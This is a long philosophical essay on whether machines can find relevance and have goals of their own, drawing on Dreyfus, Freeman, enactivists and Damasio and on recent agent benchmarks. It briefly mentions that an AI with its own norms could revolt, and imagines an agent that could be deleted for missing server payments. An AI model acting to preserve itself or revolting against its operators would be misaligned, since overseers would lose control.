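Dreyfus gives the example of a teacher in a classroom. She ignores the chalk dust in the corners and the marks on the desks but attends to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows, and she takes it for granted that writing "open windows" on the board will not open any. A few things stand out to her before she starts to reason, without any rule, because she has a body that gets too hot, an interest in teaching the class, and years of practice in rooms like this one. What she learns changes how the room looks to her, and Merleau-Ponty called this feedback the intentional arc.

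In Dreyfus's account of motivation, someone looking at a picture moves to where she can see it best without working out the distance. She feels a tension when she is badly placed, and she moves to reduce it. Dreyfus compares this to a radio beacon that is silent while a plane is on course and signals more strongly the further the plane strays. She does not have to represent the best position to be drawn towards it. On this view, much of what people do is motivated without any inner statement of a goal, so writing a goal into a system does not give it the kind of motivation people have.

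### Three attempts that did not satisfy him

By 2007, several researchers had tried to build or describe AI along these lines. Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built mobile robots that continually consulted their sensors instead of keeping an internal description of their surroundings, so they had no stored facts to go out of date when something moved. Dreyfus thought this an important advance, but the robots did not learn and responded only to the fixed features that their sensors could pick up. Brooks had avoided the frame problem by building something like an ant. He and Daniel Dennett then set out to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak, handle objects and protect itself. According to Dreyfus, the project had met none of its goals and Cog was already in a museum. He repeats his brother's joke that expecting to get from insects to humans by adding a little complexity is like counting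 the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards the moon.

Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which penguins and the player kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented things by their role for the player at that moment, rather than recording each block by name and position, so any block could become the one to kick. Dreyfus admits that Agre understood one point in Heidegger better than Dreyfus did at the time, which is that in skilled activity people respond to what something is for rather than to an object with a function attached. But Agre had decided the possible roles in advance, and a rule triggered the kick. Pengi therefore could not adapt, as a player must, when experience changes what is relevant.

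The philosopher Michael Wheeler, whose book Dreyfus was reviewing, proposed "action-oriented" representations, which hold only what an action needs, such as a series of turns rather than a map. Wheeler also drew on the idea that notebooks and other tools can be parts of a mind. Dreyfus replied that a system with thousands of lean representations still has to find the one that fits. He agreed with Wheeler that direct physical coupling between brain and world must account for much of our ability to pick out what is relevant, but insisted that at the most basic level it must account for all of it.

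### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus preferred a model by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had spent years recording brain activity in alert, moving rabbits. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. Connections between neurons that are active together in its olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose, then grow stronger, and they do so in proportion to how far the find satisfied the rabbit's need. One can write this as

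$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto n\,x_i x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activity of two neurons, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between them, and $n$ is how far the result met the need.

The next time the rabbit is hungry and smells something similar, the whole olfactory bulb becomes chaotically active and then settles into a stable pattern, which Freeman calls an attractor. The rabbit's past experience with carrots has shaped this pattern, so it reflects what carrots have meant to the rabbit rather than the chemistry of the smell, and it prepares the rabbit to eat. If things go worse than expected, the brain jumps to another attractor, perhaps one for dragging the carrot away. Learning a new smell slightly changes the patterns for all the others.

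Dreyfus liked this model because it has no list of facts to search and no separate step in which the brain assigns importance to what it has sensed. He accepted that a digital computer could run it, and said Freeman had already programmed it. So he did not think computers were inherently unable to tell what is relevant.

His account also gives away more than he seems to have noticed. In a footnote he says that Freeman's model needs reinforcement learning to explain how the rabbit actually gets to the carrot. In the kind he names, temporal-difference learning, the system keeps an estimate $V$ of the reward to come and corrects it by the error

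$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. If the carrot turns out to be beyond reach, the estimate falls and the rabbit tries something else. In both formulas, hunger enters as a number. As far as learning what is relevant goes, a number from a scoring procedure could do the same job. Hunger may well be more than a number, but then the difference has to lie somewhere other than in how well the rabbit finds carrots.

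Freeman contrasted the rabbit's brain with computer memory, where each item has its own address and adding a new one leaves the old ones unchanged. The contrast holds for ordinary software, but training a language model adjusts a shared set of weights, with no separate place for each fact. Dreyfus and Dreyfus opened *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* with an epigraph from two researchers, who said that information is "stored everywhere", which describes such a network well. A deployed model still differs from the rabbit because its weights usually stay fixed after training, while the rabbit goes on learning.

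### A prediction and a thesis

Dreyfus thought Freeman's model would not be enough to give us intelligent machines. What a rabbit finds significant depends on its needs, its size and its ways of moving, and what people find significant depends on theirs. He argued that a programmer would therefore have to include a model of a body very like ours, with our desires, pleasures, pains and cultural background, before anything could "count as significant for [the machine] so that it could learn" to behave intelligently among us. He thought there was no chance of anyone doing this.

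That sentence joins two claims. The first is a prediction that no system will cope intelligently with our world without such a body or a detailed model of one. The second is that nothing is relevant to the machine itself. The words "so that" connect them, since Dreyfus thought the machine would fail because nothing mattered to it. But a machine could turn out to be competent even if nothing is relevant to it, so the two claims need separate tests.

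### What happened to the prediction

Language models do not choose among frames. As a model processes a token, it computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how much each earlier token $j$ should influence the current token $i$, and it turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Training sets the numbers that produce the scores. Everything in the current text gets a weight at once, so the regress does not start, at least for that text. An agent still has to choose which files to open and which notes to keep, and Dreyfus's problem applies to those choices.

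ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games released in March 2026, directly tests whether a machine can tell what is relevant. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by acting what the controls do, which features of the screen matter and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that humans can solve all the games. At the release, the best AI models scored under 1%, roughly what Dreyfus would have expected.

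Scores then rose quickly, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and carries information from one move to the next. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Adapter with an older model's 7.8% on Standard. The latest results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on figures the foundation released in December.

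| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | TNW |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

On the Standard harness, a model has to judge relevance during play by deciding which of the things it has seen will matter later. With the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with no extended reasoning, far above its best Standard score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with its reasoning retained. Simple forgetting may explain much of this, but the results fit the idea that choosing what to keep is harder for these systems than using what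 they have kept.

The Standard scores alone refute the strong form of the prediction, and efficiency also counts against it. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and expected that an AI might need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game. ARC Prize reports that on 96% of levels on the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human who finished the level. It did this partly by writing down compact symbolic models of each game, with rules and coordinates, which are the kind of representation that Dreyfus called part of the problem. Dreyfus could answer that the network had to pick out what mattered before it could write anything down. That is probably right, but the network would have done so without having any needs.

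A follower of Dreyfus can object that these games are micro-worlds, the name AI programmers of the 1960s and early 1970s gave to artificial settings in which they had fixed in advance the few features that could matter. ARC Prize itself says that the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* repeats this caution. The objection limits what the scores prove, but ARC-AGI-3 is a much harder case than Pengi's ice blocks, because Agre programmed Pengi with what to respond to and how, whereas Astra had to find this out.

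METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to paid work. Its time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That horizon has lengthened steeply since 2023, and a long task gives a model many chances to attend to the wrong thing. But most of the tasks are software problems with a clear aim and automatic scoring, and METR warns that a horizon of several hours does not mean a model can do any job that takes a person that long. Someone has also already separated each task from its surroundings, which is part of what Dreyfus said machines could not do.

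Fable 5.2 has reportedly done well on a test of bodily skill, where Dreyfus's prediction should be safest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot, and outperformed most AI systems built to control robots. The article draws on Anthropic's own announcement, and a simulated robot is easier to control than a real one. Even so, Dreyfus and Brooks both held that perception and movement have to come first, with higher thought built on top, whereas this model was trained largely on text and only later controlled a robot's arms.

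Only a narrower version of Dreyfus's prediction still holds. In his example of a bet on a horse race, the decisive fact might be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A language model can easily explain why either would matter. It is less certain that an agent would notice such a fact unprompted, in a situation nobody had simplified for it. The agents that Tian and colleagues tested against about sixty overlapping faults mostly did badly, and a person who stood to lose the shop might have seen sooner which fault to fix. But that is a difference in reliability, and it has been shrinking in other tests.

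### Borrowed relevance

One defence of Dreyfus is that language models succeed because people with bodies have already picked out what is relevant. People write about wet raincoats, late deliveries and sick children because these things matter to them, and they rarely write about the number of threads in a sleeve. A model that learns to predict their text learns what they attend to. Human judges then reward the answers they find useful, so the model's training also reflects the judges' priorities. On this view, the body that Dreyfus thought necessary belongs to the people who wrote and rated the text.

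This is probably a correct account of much that language models do. But using it to defend Dreyfus's prediction means giving up his main point, that the machine would need a model of our body and motivations, because it now appears that the traces people leave in text can serve instead. Borrowing from text also explains less in an unfamiliar game, where no one has written down what matters. A model may bring general expectations from human text, such as that a locked door has a key, but it has to find this game's key for itself. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. If "from scratch" means without general human text, then some of the ability to find what is relevant does not come from people's writing, although people did design the puzzles.

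### Is finding relevance a computation?

Johannes Jaeger, John Vervaeke and colleagues make a more radical argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). "Relevance realization" is their term for the process by which an organism comes to treat some things in its surroundings as significant. They argue that an algorithm works in a small world, where someone has already defined the symbols, the permitted steps and the problem. An organism lives in a large world, where problems are ill-defined and most of what it could attend to has no label. It has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before any computing can begin. An algorithm for doing this would need a well-defined version of that task, and the regress would start again. They conclude that relevance realization cannot be a computation and trace it to the way living things maintain themselves.

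The argument works against a program whose designers must supply its categories. It is less convincing against a trained network, because the designers never had to list the concepts that the network ends up using. The network's inputs are well defined, since each is one of a fixed set of tokens, but those tokens can describe an unlimited range of situations, including badly defined ones. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that the designers already framed the problem when they chose the tokens and the training objective. But a rabbit's nose also responds only to certain chemicals, and the rabbit did not choose them. If inherited framing is acceptable in the rabbit, we need a separate reason to reject it in the network.

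They also go further than Dreyfus, who was willing to accept a computer program as a model of how a brain picks up significance. The two views could be reconciled if the program would only simulate relevance, and nothing would really be relevant to it. This could be true however well the program performed, and it returns us to the thesis about significance.

### Relevant to whom?

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of the thesis because ARC Prize describes its games as rewarding "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". However, the designers have fixed what counts as winning in each game. The system has to discover that end state, such as blocks matching a pattern, and then pursue it. This is impressive goal-directed behaviour but not self-direction, because the system did not choose the goal.

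While the system plays, its moves depend on which features are relevant to winning, so some things matter to it in a thin sense. Dreyfus meant a thicker sense, in which the carrot is relevant to the rabbit because the rabbit needs to eat. A high score can't show whether the system stands to lose anything if it fails a level. A program that finds the one dangerous shadow on a chest scan has picked out something relevant, but it is relevant because of what the patient stands to lose.

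So the failed prediction does not refute the thesis, but it leaves it with less support. While machines were bad at finding what is relevant, Dreyfus could offer their lack of needs as the best explanation, and every failure counted as evidence for both claims. Now that machines without needs can often find what is relevant, he would have to argue directly that needs give an animal a stake that a reward signal does not give a program. He says that the rabbit learns from what satisfies its hunger, but he does not explain why satisfying hunger is good for the rabbit in a way that a higher score is not good for a program.

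## Enactivism: goals come from a life that can fail

In 1943, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purpose in a way that a machine could satisfy. Their paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system keeps acting to shrink the gap between its present state and a target state. For a homing torpedo, the simplest version is

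$$u = k\,(g - x)$$

where $x$ is the direction the torpedo is heading, $g$ is the direction of the ship, $u$ is how far the rudder turns and $k$ is a constant. Rosenblueth and his co-authors contrasted the torpedo with a gun. A gunner can use a gun for a purpose, but they called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful".

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who had studied with Heidegger, disagreed. In a 1953 essay, reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he distinguished serving a purpose from having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking ships, but it loses nothing by missing, and a hit destroys it. An animal also senses and moves in response, but Jonas thought that a need connects the two. It goes after food because it is hungry, and it would die without it.

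Jonas traced this need to metabolism. An organism constantly replaces its matter, so it does not depend on any particular atoms, but it does depend on getting new ones. He called this condition "needful freedom". A torpedo in a storeroom is still a torpedo, but an organism that stops metabolising is normally dead, so an organism has to act to stay alive. This is an answer to the question Dreyfus left open. Eating is good for the rabbit because the rabbit would soon die without it, while a program that gets a low score is no closer to ceasing to exist.

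According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas thought that phenomenology, rather than scientific explanation, gives us our grounds for believing that purposes are real. He did not offer his idea as a scientific theory, but enactivists adopted it and tried to find a basis for it in biology.

### From self-production to better and worse

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for what they thought distinguished living things. The reactions inside a cell build its membrane, which separates the cell from its surroundings and keeps the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than the factory itself.

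Maturana and Varela originally described living things as purposeless machines and regarded talk of goals as something observers add. Varela later changed his mind. In "Life after Kant" (2002), he and Andreas Weber returned to Immanuel Kant's idea of a natural purpose, a thing whose parts produce and maintain one another. A tree's leaves feed the trunk that grew them, whereas the wheels of a watch move one another but do not make or repair one another. Kant thought we cannot help judging trees as if they were purposes, but cannot know that they are. Weber and Varela argued that self-production makes the purpose real. A cell that produces itself has something to preserve, and other things become good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to a cell that can metabolize it.

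Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found a gap in this account. Self-production by itself only separates the states in which a cell can keep producing itself from those in which it can't. A starving cell is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies. On this account, no living state is better or worse for the cell than another, so it makes no sense to say that the cell is improving its situation.

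Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can register that it is heading for the edge of $V$ and act to turn back. If $d(x)$ is the distance from its present state $x$ to the nearest edge, then when $d$ is small, the system acts so as to turn

$$\dot d < 0 \quad\text{into}\quad \dot d \ge 0$$

where $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance is changing. Some changes are then worse than others for the system well before any of them kills it. A cell with an unusually tough membrane might survive the same dangers without registering any of them, but it would only be robust. It would not be adaptive.

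Enactivists also made their theory less dependent on chemistry. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) consider the label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading, because the newer theory extends the original idea and perhaps departs from it. Their basic notion is autonomy, which requires that a system's processes depend on one another in a closed network and that the network be precarious, meaning that these processes would run down without the network's continuing activity. Chemical self-production is only one way to meet this definition. An intrinsic norm is a standard of success or failure set by the system's own organisation and not by a designer or observer. Precariousness is supposed to explain where such a norm comes from, because a system that would persist whatever it did could not do well or badly at persisting.

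### A bacterium climbs a sugar gradient

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned these ideas into a definition of agency. They reviewed definitions from software engineering, robotics, philosophy and psychology, and found that most describe a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms. They then set three conditions for agency: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros explain these conditions with the example of a bacterium looking for sugar.

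The gut bacterium *E. coli* cannot steer. It swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the concentration of an attractant, such as a sugar, over the last second or so with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, and the bacterium gradually drifts towards the source.

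A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets the condition of individuality because its metabolism produces its parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Nobody has to decide where the bacterium ends, whereas someone has to decide whether a language-model agent includes its folder of notes. The bacterium meets the condition of normativity because it has to keep producing itself. Nutrients are good for it because they sustain its metabolism, and poisons are bad for it because they damage that metabolism, whether or not anyone has ever studied bacteria. It meets the condition of interactional asymmetry because it moves itself towards the sugar, whereas a dead bacterium carried there by a current would not be doing anything.

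Asymmetry requires a system to act, not just benefit from what happens. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a hospital patient cared for by a nurse. The nurse's work serves the patient's norms, since the patient needs to recover, but the nurse is the one who acts. The torpedo, by contrast, arguably does quite well on asymmetry, since it supplies its own propulsion and corrects its own course. But it does not produce itself, and whether it ought to hit the ship depends entirely on the navy.

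### How habits could ground other goals

Most of what people want has little to do with metabolism. To explain this, enactivists claim that behaviour, like chemistry, can form self-maintaining networks. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. Each time someone bites her nails, she strengthens the neural and muscular patterns behind the biting and becomes more likely to do it again. The habit maintains itself, but Barandiaran and Rama think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and nail-biting does seem to continue regardless of the biter's interests.

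In their view, norms of behaviour appear once many habits depend on each other. Suppose a woman runs every morning, which helps her sleep, which helps her get up in time to run. Drinking late at night would endanger this routine, so it is bad for a way of life that her own activity keeps going. Barandiaran and Almendros give a similar account of writing their own paper. They struggle over a sentence because they want to make a good contribution, and they want to contribute because they identify as philosophers, an identity that lasts only as long as they keep acting on it. This is close to Heidegger's for-the-sake-of-which, but it has the advantage of starting from something much simpler. A newborn who wants milk has needs and a few simple patterns of behaviour, and she can build on these until she becomes a carpenter.

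Errors also become possible without an outside judge. In an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place, A, and a baby retrieves it. The adult then hides it in another place, B, while the baby watches, and babies of about nine months often still reach for A. Barandiaran and Rama describe this as a lack of coordination between the baby's goal of getting the toy and the way of reaching that she has just practised. Because she wanted the toy, she has failed by her own standard.

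Barandiaran and Rama require goal-directed behaviour to begin in relation to a goal, adjust on the way, and end meaningfully, when the system registers success, keeps trying or sensibly gives up. The website agent appears to do all of this. It starts when the checkout fails, tries another repair when one does not work, and stops when orders go through. They therefore have to look for the difference in what the agent's goals contribute to, rather than in its behaviour. In a person, failure at one goal can disrupt other goals and the habits that hold them together. They also insist that the relevant organisation exists now and, unlike many philosophers, do not derive norms from evolutionary history. This has some intuitive appeal, because a bacterium that formed by chance yesterday would need sugar as much as any other.

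### Two principles for enactive AI

Tom Froese and Ziemke explained what this would mean for engineers in "Enactive Artificial Intelligence" (2009). They argued that a sensorimotor body does not give a robot concerns of its own. Their principle of constitutive autonomy requires that a system generate its own identity as a system. Their principle of adaptivity requires that it actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability.

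Constitutive autonomy and adaptivity are both needed because a system could have one without the other. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low has adaptivity, or something like it, but not constitutive autonomy. An engineer decided that the battery level should count, and the robot still exists when its battery is flat. A system with constitutive autonomy but no adaptivity would be like Di Paolo's starving cell, which has something to lose but does nothing to prevent the loss.

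Under these principles, an engineer who specifies a system's identity prevents it from generating its own. At most, she can set up conditions in which a system that generates its own identity might form. Researchers have tried this with simulations and simple robots. The principles don't require carbon or cells.

### Language models under the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, but they do not dismiss the technology. In their paper, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, they object to the phrase "stochastic parrot", partly because it is unfair to parrots, which are living agents that adapt to their surroundings. They prefer to call a language model a "library-that-talks". The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, but they think language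 models are closer to a collective human intelligence without agency.

They find that language models do not meet the requirement of individuality because people build and maintain them, and running a model neither produces nor changes it. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. The hardware is a poor candidate because it works the same way whatever program it runs.

On normativity, a language model risks nothing when it does badly. Engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces, and the model does not use this measure after training. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models are "purpose-structured", because they learn from text that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bound", because later training keeps their output within limits that people accept. A recipe written by a model is therefore structured as a plan for feeding someone, although the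 model is not concerned with whether anyone eats.

Barandiaran and Almendros give a more qualified verdict on interactional asymmetry. A bare language model has no internal state and only reacts to its prompt. They compare it to something rolling down a fixed slope, with an element of chance. But each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and agent software adds memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and contact with other models. With such additions, they write, a model can partly escape the fixed slope by reshaping it while rolling.

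They compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison undermines part of their case. Leonard is as much an agent as anyone in the film, and he is determined to find his wife's killer. If amnesia does not stop him from having goals, a language model's lack of memory can't be what stops it from having them, and adding memory would not give it goals.

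### What memory and long loops change

The technical description in *Transforming Agency* takes GPT-3, a model from 2020, as its standard case, so some of its findings fit current systems less well than others. The claim that the system has no internal state is true of a model with fixed weights and nothing else, but not of an agent that keeps files, retains its reasoning and consults both before acting. An agent can also write instructions for its own later steps. When the website agent carries out sixty commands after one sentence from the operator, the details of what it does depend far more on the agent than on her. She did start the process, but the bacterium also responds to what reaches it, and no organism acts without any outside influence. The asymmetry condition therefore no longer counts strongly against language-model agents, and Barandiaran and Almendros already regarded their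 finding on asymmetry as their weakest.

Their main sign that models lack norms is also out of date. They observe that a model can often identify its errors when asked but does not "realize" them unprompted. In tests by Tian and colleagues, however, Claude Code moved on from its failed repairs without being told to. Other agents are worse at this, and an agent that checks its work may be following a habit from training, but failure to notice mistakes no longer reliably distinguishes language models from living things.

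Losing this sign does not refute the claim about normativity, because that claim was about where the standard comes from. However well the website agent checks whether orders go through, it is applying the operator's standard. A longer memory lets it compare more results with that standard, and prompting itself lets it derive new subtasks from the standard, but neither gives it anything to lose if the site stays down. An enactivist can therefore accept every recent improvement in agents and still hold her view.

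Individuality is a little less clear. An agent's notes affect what it does later, so its own activity does change it to some extent. Language models can even develop something like a single habit. "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" (Holtzman et al., 2020) reports that once a model starts repeating a phrase, each repetition makes the next one more likely. This fits the riverbed image and is also an example of a habit that resembles a parasite. But the notes would stay on the disk unchanged if the agent never ran again, so they are not precarious, and the repeated phrases don't sustain any other process.

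Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that this lack of norms may be an intended safety feature rather than a flaw. A system with its own norms could still accept commands and even make other people's goals its own, but it could also revolt.

### Is it only mimicry?

Jaeger, who denied with Vervaeke and colleagues that finding relevance is a computation, goes further than Barandiaran and Almendros. In "Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry" (2024), he argues that artificial agents imitate agency and that the present approach to AI is very unlikely ever to produce real agency. An organism manufactures itself and can set its own goals, whereas an algorithm pursues a target that someone outside it has defined. He also points out that computers keep software separate from hardware. Engineers design them so that a program runs the same way on any suitable machine, whatever condition the last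 machine was in. In a cell, by contrast, the molecules that carry out the work are themselves products of that work.

This separation more or less removes precariousness. If the website agent's server burns down, the operator can restore it from a backup, and the agent will have lost at most its latest notes.

But "mimicry" is a misleading word for some of what agents do. An autopilot really flies the plane, unlike a flight simulator, which only imitates flying. In the same way, the website agent really repairs the site, and its behaviour is goal-directed in exactly the same sense as an engineer's. It may mimic the worry that would keep an engineer working on the fault. Jaeger can say that goals without self-production are not the system's own, but enactivists already share that premise, so his argument does not add independent support for it.

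### Why should persistence yield norms?

Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward challenge that premise in "Lived Experience and Cognitive Science" (2016). They argue that Jonas anthropomorphised living things when he attributed concern for survival and a kind of desire to all of them, and that enactivists followed him. They recommend a return to Maturana, who never accepted Varela's change of mind. On Maturana's view, a cell conserves its organisation for as long as its structure and surroundings allow, and then it disintegrates. Only an observer who compares the two outcomes would call disintegration a failure.

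However, "the cell will fall apart without sugar" states what will happen under certain conditions, and it does not follow that the cell ought to get sugar. A candle flame also helps keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air, and the flame goes out if either supply stops. Yet few people think a flame is doing badly when it flickers.

Enactivists can reply that a flame doesn't make its wick or wax, or do anything different when it is about to go out, whereas the bacterium produces its own parts and changes its behaviour as conditions change. A critic may then ask why these additions matter so much. The torpedo regulates its behaviour without having norms of its own, and the flame is precarious without having any norms at all, so perhaps combining regulation with precariousness doesn't produce norms either.

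The reply can be defended if the norm is modest. A system that regulates its behaviour can fall short of a norm, and if the system is precarious, nobody outside it has to set that norm. These two features seem enough to say that sugar is good for the bacterium in the way that water is good for an oak. The bacterium then stands to gain or lose by what happens, which is the thick sense of "matters". Saying that the bacterium is concerned about what happens is a further claim, and Villalobos and Ward are right to resist it.

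Barrett is also unsure whether the enactivist turn to norms restores genuine purpose to biology or just gives a more sophisticated explanation of why organisms look purposeful. He also asks whether a purely proscriptive norm, one that only rules things out, could be enough. The set $V$ rules out the states that would kill the cell, and adaptivity adds the norm of staying away from them. Neither gives the cell anything to aim for once it is safe, whereas most human goals are positive aims.

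Some enactivists follow Jonas in answering the charge that it is anthropomorphic to attribute purposes to cells. They argue that the biologist who says a cell is only chemistry is herself an organism with purposes. Purposes therefore exist in nature, and it would be strange if they had appeared from nowhere in human beings. This is a good reason to look for simpler forms of purpose in other living things, but purposes might have begun with nervous systems rather than with the first cells.

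### People who act against their own survival

A hunger striker deliberately refuses food that her body needs. If every goal ultimately served biological survival, her refusal would be a malfunction. Enactivists instead say that she is maintaining an identity beyond her biological one, as a political prisoner who does not give in, and that this identity depends on what she does at least as much as her body depends on food. Goals beyond survival can therefore conflict with survival, even though they depend on a living body.

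The answer is plausible for the hunger striker, but it is easy to stretch too far. Someone may want to stop being the person she has been, and an old man may plant walnut trees that will bear well only after his death. An enactivist can say that she is maintaining an identity as someone who can change, and he an identity as someone who provides for others. But if every goal counts as maintaining whatever identity includes it, the theory no longer excludes anything. The theory needs a way to identify the web of habits independently of the goals that the web is supposed to explain. Studying how particular habits support or disrupt each other is a reasonable start.

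Pacific salmon are a problem for enactivism at the biological level. They stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die, and they have no political identity to preserve. Reproduction and evolutionary history explain their behaviour, but self-preservation doesn't. Enactivists could widen the system to include the line of descent, but then the individual salmon would no longer be the source of the norm, as the condition of individuality was supposed to guarantee it would be.

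The appeal to habits also makes it harder for enactivists to rule out machines with goals of their own. If a web of habits can ground norms because it maintains itself, then metabolism is not the only thing that can. Human habits always belong to a living body, but an enactivist who relies on this fact would still need to explain why habits require one.

### Machines, or only machines with nothing to lose?

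The three conditions, strictly applied, exclude systems that do not produce or maintain themselves, whatever they are made of. Barandiaran and Almendros accept this. They say that individuality and normativity emerge from the "deep materiality" of organisms, but they see no reason to rule out new forms of agency in digital systems. Jaeger is more pessimistic, but he is also criticizing a way of building machines.

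Suppose the operator lets the website agent pay for its own server out of the shop's takings, and the hosting company will delete the agent if it misses a payment. Failing to repair the checkout could now end the agent's existence. Most enactivists would still say the agent is not precarious in their sense, because the company could waive the bill and the agent's files do not decay on their own. Deletion is a penalty that somebody has attached to failure, much as an engineer might attach a lower reward.

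The distinction is reasonable, but it is less sharp than Jonas made it. Some bacteria form spores that show little or no metabolic activity and revive years later, and doctors have thawed human embryos after decades in a freezer, so metabolism can evidently stop without the organism dying. An enactivist can reply that a spore is not acting while it is dormant, that it slowly deteriorates, and that only a metabolising cell could have made it. But disks deteriorate too, and files now survive in the long run because engineers keep copying them. If an agent had to maintain itself by replacing failing machines, repairing damaged files and finding power, it would come much closer to meeting the conditions. It is not obvious what it would still lack except chemistry, which the conditions do not mention.

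A virtual organism is harder to judge. Its parts may decay under the simulation's rules, so it must keep rebuilding itself, but the computer running it is in no danger and the programmer can restart everything. The virtual organism is precarious if precariousness depends only on organisation, but not if it requires a physical tendency to run down, because only the computer could have that tendency, and the computer does not maintain itself. Enactivists have reason to require the physical tendency, since they think of life as something that matter does, but their emphasis on organisation makes this requirement hard to insist on.

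### Needing sugar and swimming towards it

Even a living organism can behave in ways that don't serve its needs. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards the sugar galactose even when a mutation prevents it from metabolising galactose, and that some chemicals attract it although it can hardly use them. Its receptors respond to particular molecules, and evolution connected those receptors to the machinery that makes it swim. In this respect, the bacterium is more like the torpedo than Jonas supposed. It steers by these molecules rather than by its needs, and following them usually meets its needs only because it did so for its ancestors.

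An enactivist can answer that swimming towards useless galactose is a mistake only because the bacterium needs something, and that the torpedo has no needs. She can add that *E. coli* also has receptors that respond to its own energy supply, so its need partly affects where it goes. Both points are correct. But motivation has to make an outcome matter to a system and also move the system to act on it. Precariousness is a good candidate for explaining why sugar matters to the bacterium. It does not by itself explain how a creature's needs move it to act, since a starving animal that felt no hunger might not look for food even though its life was at risk.

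## Damasio and the affective view: value comes from regulating a body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks that feelings such as hunger and pain are the source of value for creatures like us. On this affective view, a creature cares how things turn out because it feels the state of the body it has to keep alive. Hunger prompts an animal to look for food when it needs it, and pain prompts it to protect itself when it is injured. People born unable to feel pain lack that second prompt, and as children they may chew their tongues or walk on broken bones. They can learn that burns are bad for them, but they have to remember to check for them.

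### Why water is worth more to the thirsty

Much of homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as temperature and blood sugar, happens without our noticing, as when the kidneys retain salt. Some of it requires us to act, for example by finding a drink, and feelings help motivate us to do so. Damasio distinguishes feelings from emotions. If a woman hears footsteps behind her on a dark street, her heart speeds up and her muscles tighten. Those changes, together with the brain activity that controls them, are the emotion, and her experience of them is the feeling of fear. William James argued similarly in 1884 that we are afraid of a bear because we run from it, not the other way round.

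A glass of water is worth a lot to someone who is dehydrated and very little to someone who has just drunk a litre. Damasio traces other values back to the body too, though less directly. A carpenter learns as a child that praise feels good, and years later the thought of a well-made roof brings back some of that feeling. Heidegger ended her chain of purposes in a way of being someone, whereas Damasio ends it in her feelings, which help keep her body alive.

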